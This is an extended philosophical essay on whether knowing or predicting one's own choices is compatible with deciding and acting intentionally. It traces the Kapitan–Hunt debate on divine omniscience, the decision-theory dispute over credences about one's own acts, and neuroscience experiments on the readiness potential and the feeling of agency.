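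Kapitan took La Croix's side. The gap between "never" and "cannot" is easy to close, because a God who decided would have to both know and not know the same thing at the same time. Kapitan's answer to the concert case depends on a distinction between forming a decision and rehearsing one. If someone decides at night to go swimming at nine the next morning, then when he wakes up and thinks of his swim, he is only going over a decision he has already formed. Kapitan thinks Smith is in the same position. Smith knows he will go if White invites him because he already intends to, and when he learns of the invitation he has all he needs to make up his mind, so what he foresees for tomorrow morning is a rehearsal.

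That explains the case if Smith's knowledge comes from a prior intention, but his knowledge might come from evidence instead. Smith may have noticed that he has accepted every invitation from White for years, including those he had meant to refuse. Kapitan considers a similar example from Michael Stocker. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows that his tastes will come to resemble hers, so he knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan asks whether the man really knows that his tastes will change, whether he is so eager to please her that he already intends to go, and whether what he foresees is a choice among options. These are fair doubts about the fiancé, but they don't show that every such case fails.

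Kapitan was himself unsure of Ginet's thesis, since people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs or fail to notice what they know. Someone trying to decide whether to go to a concert might have a justified belief "in the deep recesses of his doxastic storehouse" that he will go. So Kapitan looked for an argument against an all-knowing decider that didn't depend on the thesis.

### Kapitan's derivation

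He began with how things look to someone who is deciding. The argument, slightly simplified, has six steps:

1. To decide on an action is to select it from several, each of which the agent takes to be an open alternative.
2. An agent takes an action to be open only if she believes that she will do it if, and only if, she decides to.
3. She must also believe that it is still contingent whether she will do it.
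4. "Contingent" here means contingent relative to what she then believes, so that neither doing the action nor not doing it follows from her beliefs.
5. An omniscient agent believes every truth, including the truth about whether it will do the action, so one or the other always follows from its beliefs.
6. An omniscient agent therefore never takes an action to be open, and never decides.

The third step is there for cases like Sally's. She walks into an ice cream shop believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but also that her dislike of chocolate and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it. She may meet the second step's condition, but she no longer regards chocolate as an open alternative.

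Most of the later dispute was about the fourth step. Something can be contingent relative to some facts and not to others, and Kapitan considered three sets of facts. If the set includes all truths, past and future, nobody's future is open. If it includes everything that has happened up to now, a determinist contradicts herself whenever she makes a decision, because she believes that the past settles what she will do. Kapitan preferred the set of everything the agent believes, which allows a determinist to decide as long as she doesn't know what the causes will lead her to do. It also fits how people answer if asked, while deliberating, whether anything has settled the matter: they say that as far as they can tell, it is up to them.

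The derivation also gives Kapitan an answer to Quinn's suggestion about the first moment of time. A God who decided everything at that moment would have to regard his options as open at the same moment, since there was no earlier one. Regarding them as open means believing that he hasn't yet decided. Because God has no false beliefs, he would have both decided and not decided at that moment.

This argument applies to the signer even if she isn't omniscient. If she believes that she will sign, her signing follows from what she believes, and by the fourth step she can't regard it as contingent. Kapitan extended the argument from deciding to intending. People don't intend to breathe or blink, because they take it for granted that they will. He asked why anyone would bother to form an intention to do something that is going to occur anyway.

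Suppose an oracle tells the signer on Monday, before she has decided, that she will sign on Friday, and she believes it. According to Kapitan, she can't form the intention to sign while she keeps the forecast in mind. But people don't normally sign contracts without intending to. A forecast of an intentional act would therefore fail if the agent learned it too early and kept it in mind, even if she had no wish to defy it.

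### Hunt's reply

Hunt distinguished three claims: that one cannot deliberate about what one already knows will happen, that one cannot decide about it, and that one cannot intentionally do it or refrain from doing it. A believer in an all-knowing God can accept the first. Descartes saw no difficulty in denying deliberation to a being who always recognizes clearly what is true and good. The believer can also accept the second, if God acts on intentions without making decisions. But if the third is true, God isn't an agent at all. The more radical claim that people cannot do what they already know they will do is plainly false.

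Hunt therefore concentrated on intentional action, for which Kapitan had given a fuller argument in 1991. Kapitan's argument has three premises: an agent must acquire an intention at some time, she can acquire one only for an action she regards as an open alternative, and she can regard an action as open only if she doesn't know whether she will do it. Hunt rejected the first and third premises.

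Kapitan defended the premise about acquiring by arguing that nothing else distinguishes an intention from an instinct. Hunt replied with an example in which he takes an umbrella on his way out of the house because he believes that it is raining, doesn't want to get wet and is going out to buy his wife a present. These beliefs and aims make the act intentional. If he took the umbrella because of a hypnotist's suggestion, he would also have acquired the tendency to take it at a particular time, but the act wouldn't be intentional. Whether an act is intentional depends on its connection with what the agent believes and wants.

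An agent might then have intentions that it never acquired. In *Divine and Human Action*, the philosopher William Alston had explained how this could work by comparison with a physical system in which some variables depend on the values of others at the same moment. The pressure of the gas in a sealed tank, for example, depends on its current temperature. God's intentions could similarly depend on his knowledge and attitudes without coming after them. Alston agreed that an all-knowing being can't genuinely deliberate or form an intention, since it would already know at every earlier moment what it was going to do. Bruce Reichenbach likewise held, in *Omniscience and deliberation* (1984), that God could act intentionally even if foreknowledge prevented him from deliberating.

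Alston admitted that this gives us very little idea of what God's intentions are like, because our own idea of an intention comes partly from the experience of reaching a decision and keeping to it as circumstances change. His model doesn't help the signer either. She didn't always intend to sign, so she must be able to acquire the intention while knowing that she will sign.

### "I will not" and "I cannot"

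Hunt largely accepted that an agent who acquires an intention must regard the action as open, but he thought that this could mean several things, one of which is that her intention could make a difference. He wouldn't form the intention to take an umbrella if he believed that someone had welded it to the rack, or that a servant would follow him with it whenever it rained. But there are exceptions even to this. If he believed that a Dr X was about to press a switch that would make him give generously to Amnesty International, he might form the intention to give anyway, because he values taking part in a worthy cause intentionally. The signer could have the same kind of reason, even if she thought that her signature would be on the page whatever she did.

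An open action must also be contingent. Kapitan illustrated this with a man called Nathan, who has ruled out drinking whiskey, perhaps for deep-seated moral reasons. Nathan believes he could drink it if he tried, but he also believes he won't choose to, and Kapitan said that Nathan no longer regards drinking it as open. Hunt compared Nathan with a man whose step-parents beat him with umbrellas in childhood and who now has such a severe phobia that he believes he cannot intentionally touch one. Both men have a closed option in some sense, but only the man with the phobia believes he is unable to take it.

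Hunt argues that a decision closes an option only provisionally. If he decides not to take an umbrella because it belongs to someone else, he can go on to plan what coat to wear and which errands to put off, but he can still reconsider when he steps out into pouring rain. He doesn't feel the powerlessness he would feel if he had the phobia. So far, the signer's knowledge that she will sign gives her no reason to think she is unable to refuse.

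The remaining premise is that an agent must be ignorant of what she will do. Hunt describes a teacher who has decided to fail a student but hasn't yet done so. The teacher believes that he will fail the student, that he will do so only if he decides to, and that he can still decide otherwise. But the teacher has already formed his intention, and Kapitan's argument is about someone who hasn't. For that case Hunt turns to the man who reads in Goldman's book that he will kill himself. The man accepts the prediction but comes to intend the act only years later. Believing and intending are different attitudes, so a person can be committed to the belief that he will do something without being committed to doing it.

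Hunt also questioned Kapitan's use of all the agent's beliefs to determine what she can regard as open. Every event is necessary given that it happens. The signer's belief that she will sign trivially entails that she will sign, but this doesn't show that she has to. In Hunt's view, only her beliefs about the past should count, because she can't do anything about the past now. This excludes her belief about Friday. If she still inferred that she couldn't refuse, she would be making the same kind of mistake as someone who accepts the lazy argument.

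### The exchange of 1994 and 1996

Kapitan replied in 1994 by defending the claim that agents must acquire their intentions. He argued that intending settles the mind on a course of action, and that a mind can settle only if it wasn't settled before. Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, answered that this confused intending with deciding. In his example, he decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening, and he still intends to, but he isn't settling the matter now.

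Kapitan also argued that an intention to help a particular person requires information about that person, which an agent can acquire only through causal contact. Hunt replied that "acquire" has two meanings. Gold acquires its malleability from its atomic structure, but gold has never lacked it. God's knowledge of particular people could likewise depend on those people without his ever having lacked it.

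In his argument about foreknowledge, Kapitan appealed to a deliberator who, when asked what he will decide, says he hasn't made up his mind yet. Hunt replied that this example shows nothing about someone who has read his own book of life, because the deliberator in it doesn't know what he will do.

Kapitan's best new argument was that Hunt's restriction to beliefs about the past doesn't help God. God knew yesterday what he will do tomorrow, so he can believe "I knew that I would do it", which is about the past but entails that he will do it. Hunt thought this a considerable improvement and strengthened it further. Some statements about the past depend on what happens later. "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994" is true whatever happens afterwards, but "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994 for the last time" becomes false if the speaker drinks it again. Philosophers call the first a hard fact about the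 past and the second a soft fact. Whether God knew something about tomorrow depends on tomorrow, so Hunt replaced "I knew" with "I believed". God's past beliefs look more like hard facts, and because he can't be mistaken, they still entail what he will do.

Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham maintain that even God's past beliefs about the future are soft facts. Others accept that these beliefs are hard facts and block the argument in some other way. Hunt didn't try to settle this, but he pointed out that Kapitan's argument now depended on the much older dispute about whether God's foreknowledge is compatible with free will. He expected that dispute to go against Kapitan.

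This part of the exchange matters most for the signer. By Tuesday, the oracle's words on Monday are a hard fact about the past. If the oracle can't be wrong, those words entail that she will sign, and she may have reason to think she can't avoid it, even on Hunt's view. If it has only been right so far, they don't entail that she will sign. A proof from a complete description of her brain and the laws of nature would be more like the infallible oracle. Hunt allows that someone who saw that her beliefs about the past made her action necessary might rightly regard it as unavoidable, and find that this hampered her efforts to act. A compatibilist would answer that her own wishes and reasoning are among the causes the proof describes, so her action is still in her power. Hunt's defense is therefore strongest when the signer has learned what she will do without learning of anything in the past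 that guarantees it.

Kapitan also objected that people don't ignore their expectations about the future when they plan, so a rule that counts only beliefs about the past "seriously distorts practical thinking". Hunt agreed that an agent can take all her beliefs into account, but denied that every belief bears on whether she has a choice. The signer can use her knowledge about Friday to arrange a farewell lunch with her colleagues without having to treat it as an obstacle to refusing. In *Acting and the Open Future*, Kapitan (1997) still maintained that a sense of an open future is incompatible with complete foreknowledge, and that an omniscient being would be "omni-impotent".

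### Deliberating about a known outcome

Hunt had left the claim about deliberation for another occasion. Some philosophers who accept it, and who also believe that God deliberates, propose to restrict omniscience. Michael Peterson and his co-authors argued in 2009 that God is omniscient if he knows every truth he can know, and that these truths don't include the result of his deliberation while he is still deliberating. Bruce Langtry's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would also allow gaps in God's knowledge, as long as they don't result from a defect or limitation in his cognitive capacities.

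Pendergraft argues that the restriction is unnecessary because God is always sure which option is best and so has no need to deliberate. David Basinger had objected to Reichenbach that most believers would reject the idea of a God who had never deliberated about how to answer a prayer or what kind of world to create. He also thought that such a God wouldn't be free, since no two options would ever have been equally plausible to him. Pendergraft replies with the case of Silas, who chooses freely between coffee and water when he has equally good reasons for each. If his reasons for coffee became slightly stronger, it would be strange to say that his choice was no longer free.

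Pendergraft also denies that knowing the outcome prevents deliberation. In one example, Gavin is the last of many plaintiffs in a lawsuit to receive a settlement offer, which he must accept or reject on the spot. All the others have accepted and sworn not to reveal the terms, and he has no reason to think he is different. Pendergraft says that Gavin knows he will accept, but can still weigh accepting against rejecting when he enters the room and hears the terms. He has settled what he will do, but not what to do. Dana Nelkin gives a similar example, in which a friend whose relative has suddenly died calls you during the overtime of a championship game. You know from past experience that you will decide to talk to the friend, but you haven't decided yet, and you still can.

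Both examples are persuasive, partly because the evidence leaves some room for error. If the terms turned out to be outrageous, Gavin would stop believing that he was going to accept them. An opponent could say that Gavin knows but isn't certain that he will accept, and that certainty would make deliberation impossible. Pendergraft answers that when we are certain of something and can't deliberate about it, it is because we have no control over it. That may be so, but he gives no example of someone who is completely certain of what she will do and deliberates about it anyway.

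Gavin also has yet to learn the terms, so he doesn't know whether accepting is a good idea. The others presumably accepted after hearing the terms, and their choices would be poor evidence about Gavin if he didn't listen to the terms too. His deliberation therefore has a point, and his forecast may depend on it. The signer's case is similar if she knows only that she will sign. If she also knew all the terms, every other offer she would get and which option was best, she would have no reason to keep deliberating, because she would have nothing left to learn about the merits of the job.

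Foreknowledge may therefore end deliberation, particularly when it is certain and includes the reasons for the action, but it would take much more to end intentional action. Kapitan's swimmer wakes up knowing what he will do at nine, has no decision left to make, and goes swimming on purpose. A signer who learned from a report that she would take the job could likewise sign because she wanted it. Anyone who denies this would have to show that she couldn't form the intention after hearing the report, and Kapitan's argument for that depends on treating her belief about Friday as if it took away her power to refuse.

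Even if Kapitan were right, his argument would apply only while the signer had the forecast in mind. Hunt points out in *Dispositional Omniscience* that he knows Clinton won the 1992 election whether or not he is thinking about it. He suggests that God's foreknowledge might conflict less with God's agency if God, too, didn't always have it in mind. This is easier to imagine for a person than for God. The signer could spend Wednesday evening comparing salaries and commuting times, and remember only at bedtime that she already knew which job she was going to take.

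## Can one give probabilities to one's own choices? The dispute since 1977

People rarely know for certain what they will do. The signer is more likely to say that she will probably take the job, and if pressed she might put the chance at 70 percent. Philosophers call a degree of belief a "credence", and hers would be an act credence, the probability an agent gives to taking an option she is still deliberating about. Ginet's thesis was about knowing one's decision beforehand, and 70 percent falls well short of knowledge. Yet since 1977 several decision theorists have argued that someone who is making a choice should not predict it even this tentatively.

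### What the thesis rules out

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one controls and can bring about as one pleases. Isaac Levi defended a similar view from 1989 on and coined its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguished a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version says that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong version says that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all.

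Even the strong thesis is only about the choice she is making now. Her friends may give odds on it, and she may give odds on choices she will face next year. She may also say how likely she is to enjoy the work if she signs, which is a conditional probability. But the thesis does extend to events that depend on her choice. Suppose she thinks her colleagues will throw a farewell party with probability 0.9 if she signs and 0.1 if she stays. If she also gave the party an overall probability of 0.66, anyone could calculate her probability of signing as (0.66 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7. So if she can't have a probability for signing, she can't have one for the party either. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq who, on this thesis, could not say how likely his wife was to worry.

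Game theorists often assume that all the players know that everyone is rational, themselves included. A player who can work out which moves are rational would then know that she won't make any of the others, and even the weak thesis rules that out. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assigns probabilities to all kinds of propositions, including those about what the agent will do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi concludes that Jeffrey's theory must be abandoned. Rabinowicz expects the effects on game theory and decision theory to be less serious. He argues that for most purposes game theorists could assume only that each player believes the others to be rational, and that to compare her options an agent needs the probabilities of their consequences, not of the options themselves.

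### Bets on oneself

The best-known argument for the strong thesis depends on how one measures belief. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed treating a person's degree of belief as the extent to which she is prepared to act on it, and measuring it by the bets she would accept (Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). Someone who will pay up to 45 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains is 45 percent sure of rain. The amount the bet returns is its stake, and the highest price she will pay divided by the stake is her betting rate. For a belief about rain, the rate should be about the same whether the stake is large or small.

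Spohn argued that nobody has such a rate for her own present options. Suppose, for illustration, that signing is worth 10 to the signer and staying in her old job is worth 8. Someone offers her a bet that costs qS and pays S if she stays. If she buys the bet and stays, she ends up with 8 + S(1 − q). This is more than the 10 she would get by signing without the bet if q is below 1 − 2/S.

| Stake | Price at which she breaks even | Price as a share of the stake (q) |
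|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 198 | 0.99 |

If q measured how strongly she believed she would stay, she would be 60 percent sure of it when the stake was 5 and 90 percent sure when it was 20. With a stake of 2, she wouldn't pay anything. She cares whether the stake minus the price is more than 2, the amount by which she prefers signing. Someone who was 60 percent sure of rain would pay up to 3 for a stake of 5 but only up to 12 for a stake of 20. Unlike someone betting on rain, the signer can make sure she wins by staying in her job, so the bet acts as a bribe to stay.

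Rabinowicz noticed that this argument assumes she will stay if she buys the bet, but betting on an action isn't the same as deciding to do it. Suppose the stake is 20 and the price 17, and she thinks there is one chance in ten that she will sign even after buying the bet. Buying it then gives her 11 if she stays and −7 if she signs, an average of 9.2, so she does better to refuse the bet and sign. To rule out such doubts, she would have to be certain that she will act rationally. But if she was certain of that and knew that signing was the better option, she would be certain that she was going to sign, which is impossible according to the weak thesis.

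He then repaired the argument for Spohn. The argument needs only that she thinks she would *probably* stay after buying the bet. Before anyone offers the bet, she expects to sign, but once someone offers her one that pays 20 for a price of 10, she expects to buy it and stay. The offer has changed the probability it was supposed to measure. For a choice she will make next month, one could get round this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she has bought it, but if she is choosing now, she has no time to forget.

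Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing among, but he concludes that betting rates are an imperfect measure of belief. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, similarly argues that being hard to measure doesn't make act credences incoherent. This seems right, because a quantity can exist even if measuring it would change it, just as a cup of tea has a temperature even if the thermometer would heat the tea.

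Rabinowicz describes a bet that would give the signer no extra reason to sign or to stay. The signer promises either to buy or to sell a bet on her signing, at a fixed price, without any idea which the other party will demand. If she is 70 percent sure of signing and the bet pays 10 if she does, her expected gain is 7 minus the price from buying and the price minus 7 from selling. Someone who judges the promise by the worse of these two will make it only at a price of exactly 7. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of what the other party wants, and that the result depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty.

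### Levi's argument

Levi used bets in a different way. Suppose the agent decides about the job and the bet together, and the bet is on signing, the option she prefers. She can sign or stay, with or without the bet. Signing with the bet gives her 10 plus the stake minus the price, so no option is better as long as the price isn't higher than the stake. Her betting rate for signing is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will sign, and by the weak thesis staying is no longer an option for her. This would happen whenever one option was better than the others, so the principles of rational choice would never have anything left to rule out. To avoid this, Levi gives up assigning probabilities to the agent's own choices.

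Rabinowicz objected that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, the signer might be willing to sign and buy the bet at full price, but refuse the bet if she had any doubt about signing.

Levi replied in 2007 that this doubt does not apply to his example. "Sign and buy the bet" is one of her options, so she must believe that she will do both if she chooses to. To consider the bet separately from signing, she has to treat her signing as outside her control, like the weather. She may well then have a probability for signing, but she isn't deliberating about it, so deliberation can't crowd out prediction.

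That answers the motorist example, but it also weakens the argument. If the signer controls both the bet and the signature, the price she will pay reflects what she wants rather than what she expects. With a stake of 20, she would pay 20 for a bet on signing and up to 18 for a bet on staying. As probabilities, these would be 1 and 0.9, which can't both be right for two options that exclude each other. Levi agrees that such a betting rate doesn't reveal a degree of belief. He says he meant to show only that act credences can't help evaluate options, as probabilities usually do, not that they are incoherent. He allows that someone may have them while she deliberates, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon".

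Hájek rejects other steps in the argument. Rational people needn't be certain that they are rational, since their evidence for it usually leaves some doubt. Even if the signer were certain of choosing the best option, she might need all afternoon to work out which it was, and until then she could regard either choice as possible. An agent that saw the answer at once wouldn't need to deliberate, but then rationality itself would be crowding out deliberation. Hájek also denies that being certain one won't do something makes it unavailable. A diner who is certain that he will choose the red wine can still choose the white. Hunt used the same distinction between "I will not" and "I cannot" against Kapitan.

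### What act credences might be for

By this point the two sides differ mainly about whether act credences are useful. Spohn thought they were not, because a decision maker picks the act she likes most, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replied that act credences could save effort, because someone who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an option, and doesn't find it attractive at first sight, can reasonably spend less time considering it.

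Probabilities for one's own choices also help to explain why some people can't make up their minds. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death is waiting for him in one of two places and is good at predicting where he will go. As he inclines towards one place, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and so that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. Once he inclines towards the other, the same reasoning pushes him back. Spohn commented that decision theory is about which choice is rational and was never meant to describe how people reach it. If so, he and Rabinowicz may both be right.

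Joyce goes further, holding that nobody can decide deliberately without beliefs about her own decisions. As the signer finds more to like in the terms, she becomes more confident that she will decide to sign, and when she becomes certain of it, she has decided. But he agrees with Levi that these beliefs don't justify anything. In his view, it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to sign, so I should sign".

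Hájek's example is close to the contract case. Someone spends weeks choosing between jobs at two universities, and during that time one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. She would naturally think herself more likely to accept that job than she was the day before, though she is still deliberating. Hájek thinks act credences may have many other theoretical uses.

### The marathon and the lottery

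Vavova replied to Hájek the same year in *Deliberation and prediction*. She thinks that he refutes most of the arguments he considers but overlooks the best version of the thesis, partly because choosing a wine is too easy. Her main example, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who wants to run a marathon and has kept 30 percent of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People make difficult resolutions all the time, such as when they marry or give up drinking, and Vavova doesn't want to call them all irrational or insincere.

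Vavova compares the woman with the poor record to a runner who never gives up on her training but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, in which she has a 30 percent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners, but the first can control whether she keeps to her training, while the second can't control the lottery. Vavova thinks that if the first woman simply bets against herself, as the bookmaker would, she treats something under her control as if it weren't, and may bring about her own failure. Vavova says this requires "a kind of alienation from ourselves".

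Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner may use her record to plan her training, but she shouldn't treat the 30 percent figure like the odds in a lottery. Vavova tentatively suggests two ways it might differ. The runner might reasonably be more than 30 percent confident of success because the matter is up to her, or she might treat the 30 percent as a less reliable estimate. The first suggestion overlooks that her earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she broke most of them. She therefore needs some other reason to expect better odds this time. Since keeping the resolution is up to her, she can ask what she could do differently, and if she finds an answer, she has new evidence.

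### Which question she is answering

Hájek objected that the strong thesis implies that someone loses her credences when she starts to deliberate and regains them when she stops, although she has learned nothing that would justify either change. Howard Sobel made a similar point in a comment to Rabinowicz. A person who is asked in the middle of deliberating what he thinks he will do usually finds that he has an opinion, and it would be strange to say that the question created it.

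Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common. For example, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident until lunch that the butler did it, but at lunch she found new evidence and is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she *is* 75 percent confident would mislead his superior, because she has put that figure aside and hasn't yet replaced it. One could say that she still has the old credence in an inactive form, or that she has none for the moment. Liu and Price consider this largely a choice of words, and think the same of much of the dispute about act credences. If a person's phone calculated how likely she was to do each thing she was considering, whether "she" had act credences would depend on whether the phone counted as part of her.

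Their positive proposal comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. You answer a question about your belief by considering the weather, a feature of one's present state of mind that philosophers call transparency. Moran thinks choices work the same way. You normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what would be good to do. To answer the same question about a stranger, or about yourself last year, you would have to rely on evidence.

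In one of their examples, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest every morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. After a week in which his predictions are wrong, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest can't treat these as two questions. He can answer the second only by deciding the first, or else by regarding himself as an object of study, which in Moran's view means he has stopped deliberating.

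Liu and Price use this to reconcile Levi and Joyce. When Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict her choice, he means a prediction from evidence. The predictions Joyce has in mind are the beliefs that make up the agent's intention, which she forms by deliberating. Joyce also holds that while the agent deliberates, she may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. So both think that the agent settles what she will do by considering her reasons, but they disagree about whether to call the result a belief.

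This is convincing as an account of Levi and Joyce, but it doesn't fully answer Hájek. He points out that people can have credences without attending to them, so the guest might be 80 percent sure that he will order toast while thinking only about whether he is hungry. Liu and Price deny that such a figure plays the role of a credence while he decides, but not that he could store it. So they establish only that he can't make the decision by consulting the figure, and Hájek could accept that.

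Ramsey had already remarked in 1929 that someone can ask whether he will be able to keep something up, and so treat his own future action as an "intellectual problem", but only by "dissociating one's future self". He meant thinking of one's later self as one would think of another person, which is an ordinary shift of viewpoint and much milder than what psychiatrists call dissociation.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

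Joyce took the idea that intentions are a kind of belief from David Velleman, whose "Epistemic Freedom" appeared in 1989. A person's evidence doesn't normally entitle her to choose which of two incompatible things to believe, but Velleman thought that her own next act is an exception. Suppose she knows that she will do something if she believes she will, and won't if she believes she won't. She may then adopt either belief, whatever her other evidence, because adopting it will give her good evidence for it. Joyce extends this to degrees of confidence. The more confident she is that she will decide on something, the more reason she has for her confidence.

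On Friday, the signer is at the table, still undecided. "I am about to sign" and "I am about to refuse" can't both be true, but she would be right to believe whichever she settled on. Unlike a wishful belief, hers would help bring about what she believes. She settles on signing because she likes the terms, so she isn't picking a belief at random.

Her position is weaker on Monday, because believing then that she will sign on Friday doesn't guarantee that she will. She may change her mind when the quicker offer arrives on Wednesday. Joyce limits the freedom to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that depend only on her decision. To predict on Monday that she will still sign on Friday, she needs ordinary evidence that she sticks to her decisions.

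She has also accepted offers like this one for twenty years, so a friend might conclude on Friday morning that she is 99 percent likely to sign. The friend isn't wrong just because she is free to believe either that she will sign or that she won't. Liu and Price compare a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever side lands face up will be correct, yet people can have evidence beforehand that the coin is biased. In the same way, she can be entitled to either conclusion and still be much more likely to reach one than the other.

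An oracle's forecast is harder to fit in. If the signer believes an oracle who says she will sign, she has a belief about her next act but may not have decided anything, like the man in Goldman's book who believed for years that he would kill himself and only later intended to. So an intention can't be just any belief about what one will do, and Joyce adds an element of desire. It may still be true that the signer would refuse if she came to believe she would refuse, but she can't come to believe that while she trusts the oracle.

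### Being 99 percent sure

Suppose the signer herself is 99 percent sure on Friday morning that she will sign. The weak thesis allows this, because refusing is still a possibility for her. Spohn holds that she can have this probability before she starts weighing the terms and after she finishes, but that a description of her as a decision maker should leave it out. Levi later held that she may keep it as long as she doesn't use it to work out what her options are worth.

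Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek hold that she can be 99 percent sure she will sign and still deliberate. Rabinowicz would let her deliberate more briefly because she is so sure. That could be a mistake if she accepted all those earlier offers only after reading them carefully. If she now signs without reading, her record is no longer good evidence that she will choose as she did before, or that she will choose well. Vavova would see little difficulty in this case, because signing is easy, but would worry about someone who was 99 percent sure of breaking a resolution and took that as a reason not to try.

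None of them thinks the figure gives her a reason to sign. If the company cuts the salary that morning, so that signing is worth 7 to her and staying is still worth 8, she should stay, even though an hour earlier she was 99 percent sure she would sign.

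## Where the feeling of agency comes from: experiments since 1983

Even if the signer can still decide to sign, and sign on purpose, she may not feel in control as she does. The feeling of control has several parts, which Bayne (2008) shows in *The Phenomenology of Agency* with a story about a fire. Someone wakes to the smell of smoke, strains to open a blocked door, and has to choose between left and right. Then he remembers that the only copy of his manuscript is in the study, and briefly considers going back. He feels that he is the one reaching for the door, that pushing it takes effort, that he is making up his mind about the manuscript, and that it is up to him which way he turns.

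Foreknowledge might weaken some of these feelings but not others. The signer might feel that she is moving the pen but not that it is up to her whether to sign. Experimenters have mostly studied the feelings of moving and of producing an effect, which are easy to produce by having people press buttons. They have measured the feeling of deciding much less often.

### Brain activity before the urge to move

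In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked six people to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt the urge, without planning when. The participants watched a dot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and reported its position when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. According to Mylopoulos and Shepherd's *Agentive Phenomenology*, it began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, which came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet's team inferred that the brain starts an action, or at least prepares it, before the person is aware of having decided. Many people took this to mean that conscious decisions don't control what we do. If so, the signer's feeling of deciding would be mistaken whether or not she had foreknowledge.

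To obtain a readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that this procedure can make random activity look like preparation. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system changes from moment to moment roughly as follows:

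new level = old level + steady push − leak × old level + random noise

The person moves when the level crosses a threshold. In Libet's task the push is weak, because participants have to move at some point but have no reason to choose one moment over another, so the exact timing depends largely on the noise. The level rises and falls all the time, but the average includes only stretches that ended in a movement, and those end with a rise. Similarly, if one averaged a river's water levels over the days before each flood, the average would climb towards the flood even if the rain fell at random.

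Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They fitted the model to how long people waited before moving, and the same settings also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted participants at unpredictable moments with a click that signalled them to press the button at once. If the activity is always rising and falling, people should respond fastest when the click catches it near the threshold. Consistent with this, the voltage before the click had already shifted further in its usual pre-movement direction in trials with the fastest third of responses than in trials with the slowest third.

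Schurger and colleagues concluded that the brain may commit to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge. Until then, a similar rise in brain activity could have died away without any movement. They add that their study shows the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, but doesn't prove that it does. *Probing for intentions*, a later study of the early part of the signal, still describes its meaning as contested. If Schurger and colleagues are right, someone who saw the build-up begin could not have known that a movement was coming.

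Libet's participants also had no reason to care when they moved. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that had consequences. Participants chose between two charities. In some rounds their choice could bring the preferred charity $1,000, and in others it didn't affect what either charity received. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered. Taking a job is a choice that matters, so Libet's finding may not explain much about how the signer decides, although it may apply to the moment she picks up the pen.

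### Predicting a movement from the brain

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and his colleagues tried to predict what people would choose rather than when they would move. Participants in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. From the scans, the researchers predicted which button a person would press up to about ten seconds before the person reported deciding. The predictions were right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 2013 Soon's group reported a similar study in which people chose between adding and subtracting.

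In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Schurger, Maoz and the philosopher Adina Roskies argue that a prediction with this accuracy may pick up only a leaning towards one button. They think a prediction would have to be nearly perfect to show that people decide without being aware of it. They also warn that some ways of filtering the data let information from after the decision leak into the recording from before it. And many choices are predictable because people have lasting preferences. One can safely predict that a friend will brush her teeth tonight, and nobody thinks this makes her less free.

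Soon's participants never saw the predictions about them. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, came closer to showing people a forecast of their own actions. They trained a computer to recognize each participant's readiness potential as it happened. Participants tried to score points by pressing a button, and the computer showed a stop signal whenever it detected that they were probably about to move. Participants could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but not if it came later.

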